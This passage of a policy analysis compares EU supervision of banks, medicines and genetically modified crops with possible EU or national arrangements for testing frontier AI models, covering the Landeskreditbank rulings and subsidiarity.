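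Recital 87 of the final regulation gives a longer explanation, but part of it is circular. It describes one objective as an effective framework for supervision "by a Union institution", which no Member State could provide. This is an example of the problem Davies identified, because the objective already names who will do the work. The recital also gives two factual reasons: the Europe-wide structure of the banking market and the effect of one bank's failure on other Member States.

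Both reasons have counterparts in frontier AI, but the argument for central bank supervision also rested on the results of national supervisors' attempts to coordinate. No binding system of national frontier testing has existed yet, so supporters of central testing can't point to its failure. They can reasonably reply that waiting for a comparable AI crisis would be reckless, but they then have to rely on predictions.

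### Significant and less significant banks

The regulation applies to the euro area and to other Member States that choose to join. In these countries the ECB alone licenses banks, withdraws licences and approves purchases of large stakes in banks of any size. Most other supervisory work depends on whether a bank is "significant". The ECB normally supervises a bank directly if:

- its assets exceed €30 billion;
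- its assets exceed 20% of its home country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion;
- the national authority considers it important to the domestic economy and the ECB agrees;
- it is one of the three most significant banks in its country; or
- it has requested or received direct aid from the euro area's rescue funds.

The ECB can also classify a bank as significant because of its cross-border business. In 2017 it directly supervised nearly 120 large banking groups, according to Agence Europe's *ECB's direct supervision of regional bank of Baden-Württemberg is legitimate* (2017). National authorities supervise the other banks under the ECB's guidelines and general instructions. The ECB can take over the supervision of any of these banks if this is necessary to apply high standards consistently. National authorities also remain responsible for consumer protection, payment services and combating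 money laundering.

National staff help supervise even the largest banks. The ECB has a joint supervisory team for each significant banking group, led by an ECB coordinator and made up of ECB employees and supervisors from the national authorities involved. In its 2012 proposal, the Commission expected national supervisors to do much of the daily work because they knew the local markets and languages and already had the staff.

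A joint team might suit frontier testing better than the medicines procedure because it can work with a company continuously, without waiting for an application. An AI Office coordinator could lead French and German testers inside a developer's laboratory and use the EU's legal powers to get them access. National specialists could bring skills the Office lacks, although local knowledge matters less in testing a model for biological weapons risks than in assessing a loan to a local business.

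Geography also weakens this analogy. The ECB supervises banks established in the participating countries, so its inspectors can visit them, and a bank that loses its licence must stop operating there. A joint team would have no right to enter a frontier developer's laboratory in California.

Joint work can also suffer if one side has all the power. Tröger warns that treating national authorities as untrustworthy subordinates discourages them from sharing information and cooperating, which the ECB needs them to do. He adds that there is little reason to assume an inexperienced supervisor will do better work simply because it is central. The same concern applies equally to the AI Office, which is not known to have tested a frontier model before release.

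### The Landeskreditbank rulings

Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg is a German state's wholly owned development bank. The ECB classified it as significant because its assets exceeded €30 billion. The bank objected that it was very unlikely to become insolvent and that German supervision was enough to protect financial stability. It wanted the ECB to apply an exception for "particular circumstances" that make the classification inappropriate, and it cited subsidiarity and proportionality to support a broad reading of that exception.

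The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the case (T-122/15). According to its press release, *The General Court dismisses the action brought by the Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2017), the exception applies only if national authorities would be better able than the ECB to achieve the regulation's aims. This test is the reverse of the insufficiency condition. The bank had argued only that national authorities were good enough.

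The court could do this because it thought the subsidiarity test did not apply. It held that the regulation had given the ECB exclusive competence, and that national authorities supervising smaller banks were only carrying out that competence in a decentralised way. Anzini (2019) argues in *What Role is left for National Authorities within the Single Supervisory Mechanism* that bank supervision belongs to the internal market, where the Treaties make competence shared, and that the court should therefore have reviewed the ECB's decision for subsidiarity and proportionality.

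The bank appealed on points of law, relying mainly on proportionality. In *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019) (C-450/17 P), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the lower court that the ECB's competence was exclusive and covered all banks. It also held that equally good national supervision would not have been enough, and that the ECB did not have to investigate in each case whether national authorities would do better. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was more cautious in a separate case that July. It accepted the regulation because, strictly interpreted, the regulation did not transfer all bank supervision to the ECB.

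These rulings could matter for frontier models because the AI Act also gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise their developers. A Commission lawyer might argue that a developer cannot use subsidiarity to resist an individual evaluation by the AI Office, even if a national institute could do it just as well. This argument is weaker than it was for banks, because a specific treaty article allows the Council to give the ECB supervisory tasks, whereas the AI Act relies largely on the shared internal-market competence. Anzini's objection would therefore be stronger here.

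The rulings also give little guidance on whether a new law on central testing would pass the subsidiarity test, because the bank challenged the ECB's decision about it, not the validity of the regulation that gave the ECB its powers. A government that opposed a central AI tester would therefore do best to challenge the law itself before the tester started making decisions under it.

Legislators exempted the bank from ECB supervision after it had failed to persuade two courts that national supervision should continue. Anzini reports that the European Parliament and the Council adopted a directive adding the bank to a list of exempt institutions twelve days after it lost its appeal.

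### Genetically modified crops

The EU's rules on genetically modified crops separate the scientific assessment from the decision to grow them. Before a company can sell seeds for a new crop, the crop needs an individual assessment of its risks to health and the environment, carried out mainly by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Until 2015, a Member State that wanted to ban an authorised crop generally had to present new scientific evidence or a reassessment of existing evidence. This made bans hard to justify for governments concerned mainly about the future of small farms or the countryside.

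The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave Member States more freedom over the cultivation of genetically modified crops and cited subsidiarity as a reason. According to its preamble, cultivation has strong national, regional and local dimensions because it affects land use, farming and landscapes. Jānis Dūklavs, the Latvian agriculture minister who chaired the Council at the time, said the new rules respected the preferences of citizens and farmers (Council of the European Union, 2015). Legislators used subsidiarity here to return a decision to the Member States, whereas the Union took on more work for medicines and banking.

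A government can keep a crop out of its fields in two ways. While the Union is considering an application, the government can ask for all or part of its territory to be excluded. The exclusion takes effect unless the company insists on the original area within 30 days. If the company insists, or the government did not ask in time, the government can adopt its own ban. It must first send the Commission a draft and wait 75 days, but it does not have to follow the Commission's comments. Most Member States excluded all or part of their territory within months of the directive's adoption.

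A national ban must be proportionate and rest on compelling grounds such as land use, agricultural policy or social and economic effects. It must not conflict with the central risk assessment. A government can therefore ban a type of maize to protect organic farms, but it cannot use this directive to ban it as unsafe after EFSA has found it safe. It also cannot stop the import or sale of authorised products made from the crop.

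The directive is a useful precedent for people who want to combine central testing with national decisions about use. A Union body could test what a frontier model can do, and each government could then decide whether schools, courts or hospitals may use it. Governments may reasonably disagree about those uses even when they accept the same test results.

The precedent is much weaker for dangerous AI abilities, because a national ban does not stop attacks from abroad. Pollen and seeds can also cross borders, though this is a milder problem. Since April 2017, countries that grow genetically modified crops have had to take measures in border areas to protect neighbours that ban them, unless geography makes this unnecessary. Leaving a strip of land without maize can protect a field across the border, but nothing comparable would stop a model's output from crossing it.

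### How frontier models differ

| | Medicines | Banks | Genetically modified crops | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of products | Roughly 100 new medicines a year through the central route | Nearly 120 groups under direct ECB supervision in 2017 | Very few approved for cultivation | Few: Britain's institute tested just over 30 in about two years |
| Location of developers | Worldwide, with many in the EU | Established in the participating countries | Often outside the EU, but the crops grow on European farms | Mostly the United States and China |
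| Reversibility of release | Authorities can stop sales and recall packs, but not undo harm to patients | The ECB can withdraw a licence, but losses may already have spread | Authorities can end cultivation, but seeds and pollen may remain | A developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall published weights |
| Whether a state can keep the product out | It can refuse to pay for a centrally authorised medicine, but not normally ban its sale | It cannot easily isolate itself from a failure elsewhere | It can ban cultivation, but not imports | It can restrict a hosted service, but hardly published weights or attacks from abroad |

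The small number of frontier models makes a single testing team more practical than it would be for medicines. The EMA gains a lot from spreading its work over many national agencies, because no one laboratory could easily employ specialists in every disease. A few dozen models raise a narrower set of questions, which one well-funded team might handle. The small number would also make testing easier for a small group of national institutes, since each would need to test only a few models a year.

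A foreign drug company submits its data to the EMA because it cannot otherwise sell its medicine in Europe. That restriction protects patients well, but keeping an untested AI model off the European market gives much less protection.

Publishing an AI model's weights is harder to reverse than approving a medicine, a bank or a genetically modified crop. Regulators often learn about a medicine's rare side effects only after it goes on sale, but they can then restrict or withdraw it. If testers miss a dangerous ability in an open model, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, which is a reason to test open models more thoroughly before release.

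A government can partly keep out a hosted model. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority, but many Italians could still reach it by disguising their location. A national right of refusal modelled on the crops directive would therefore work best for a government's own public services.
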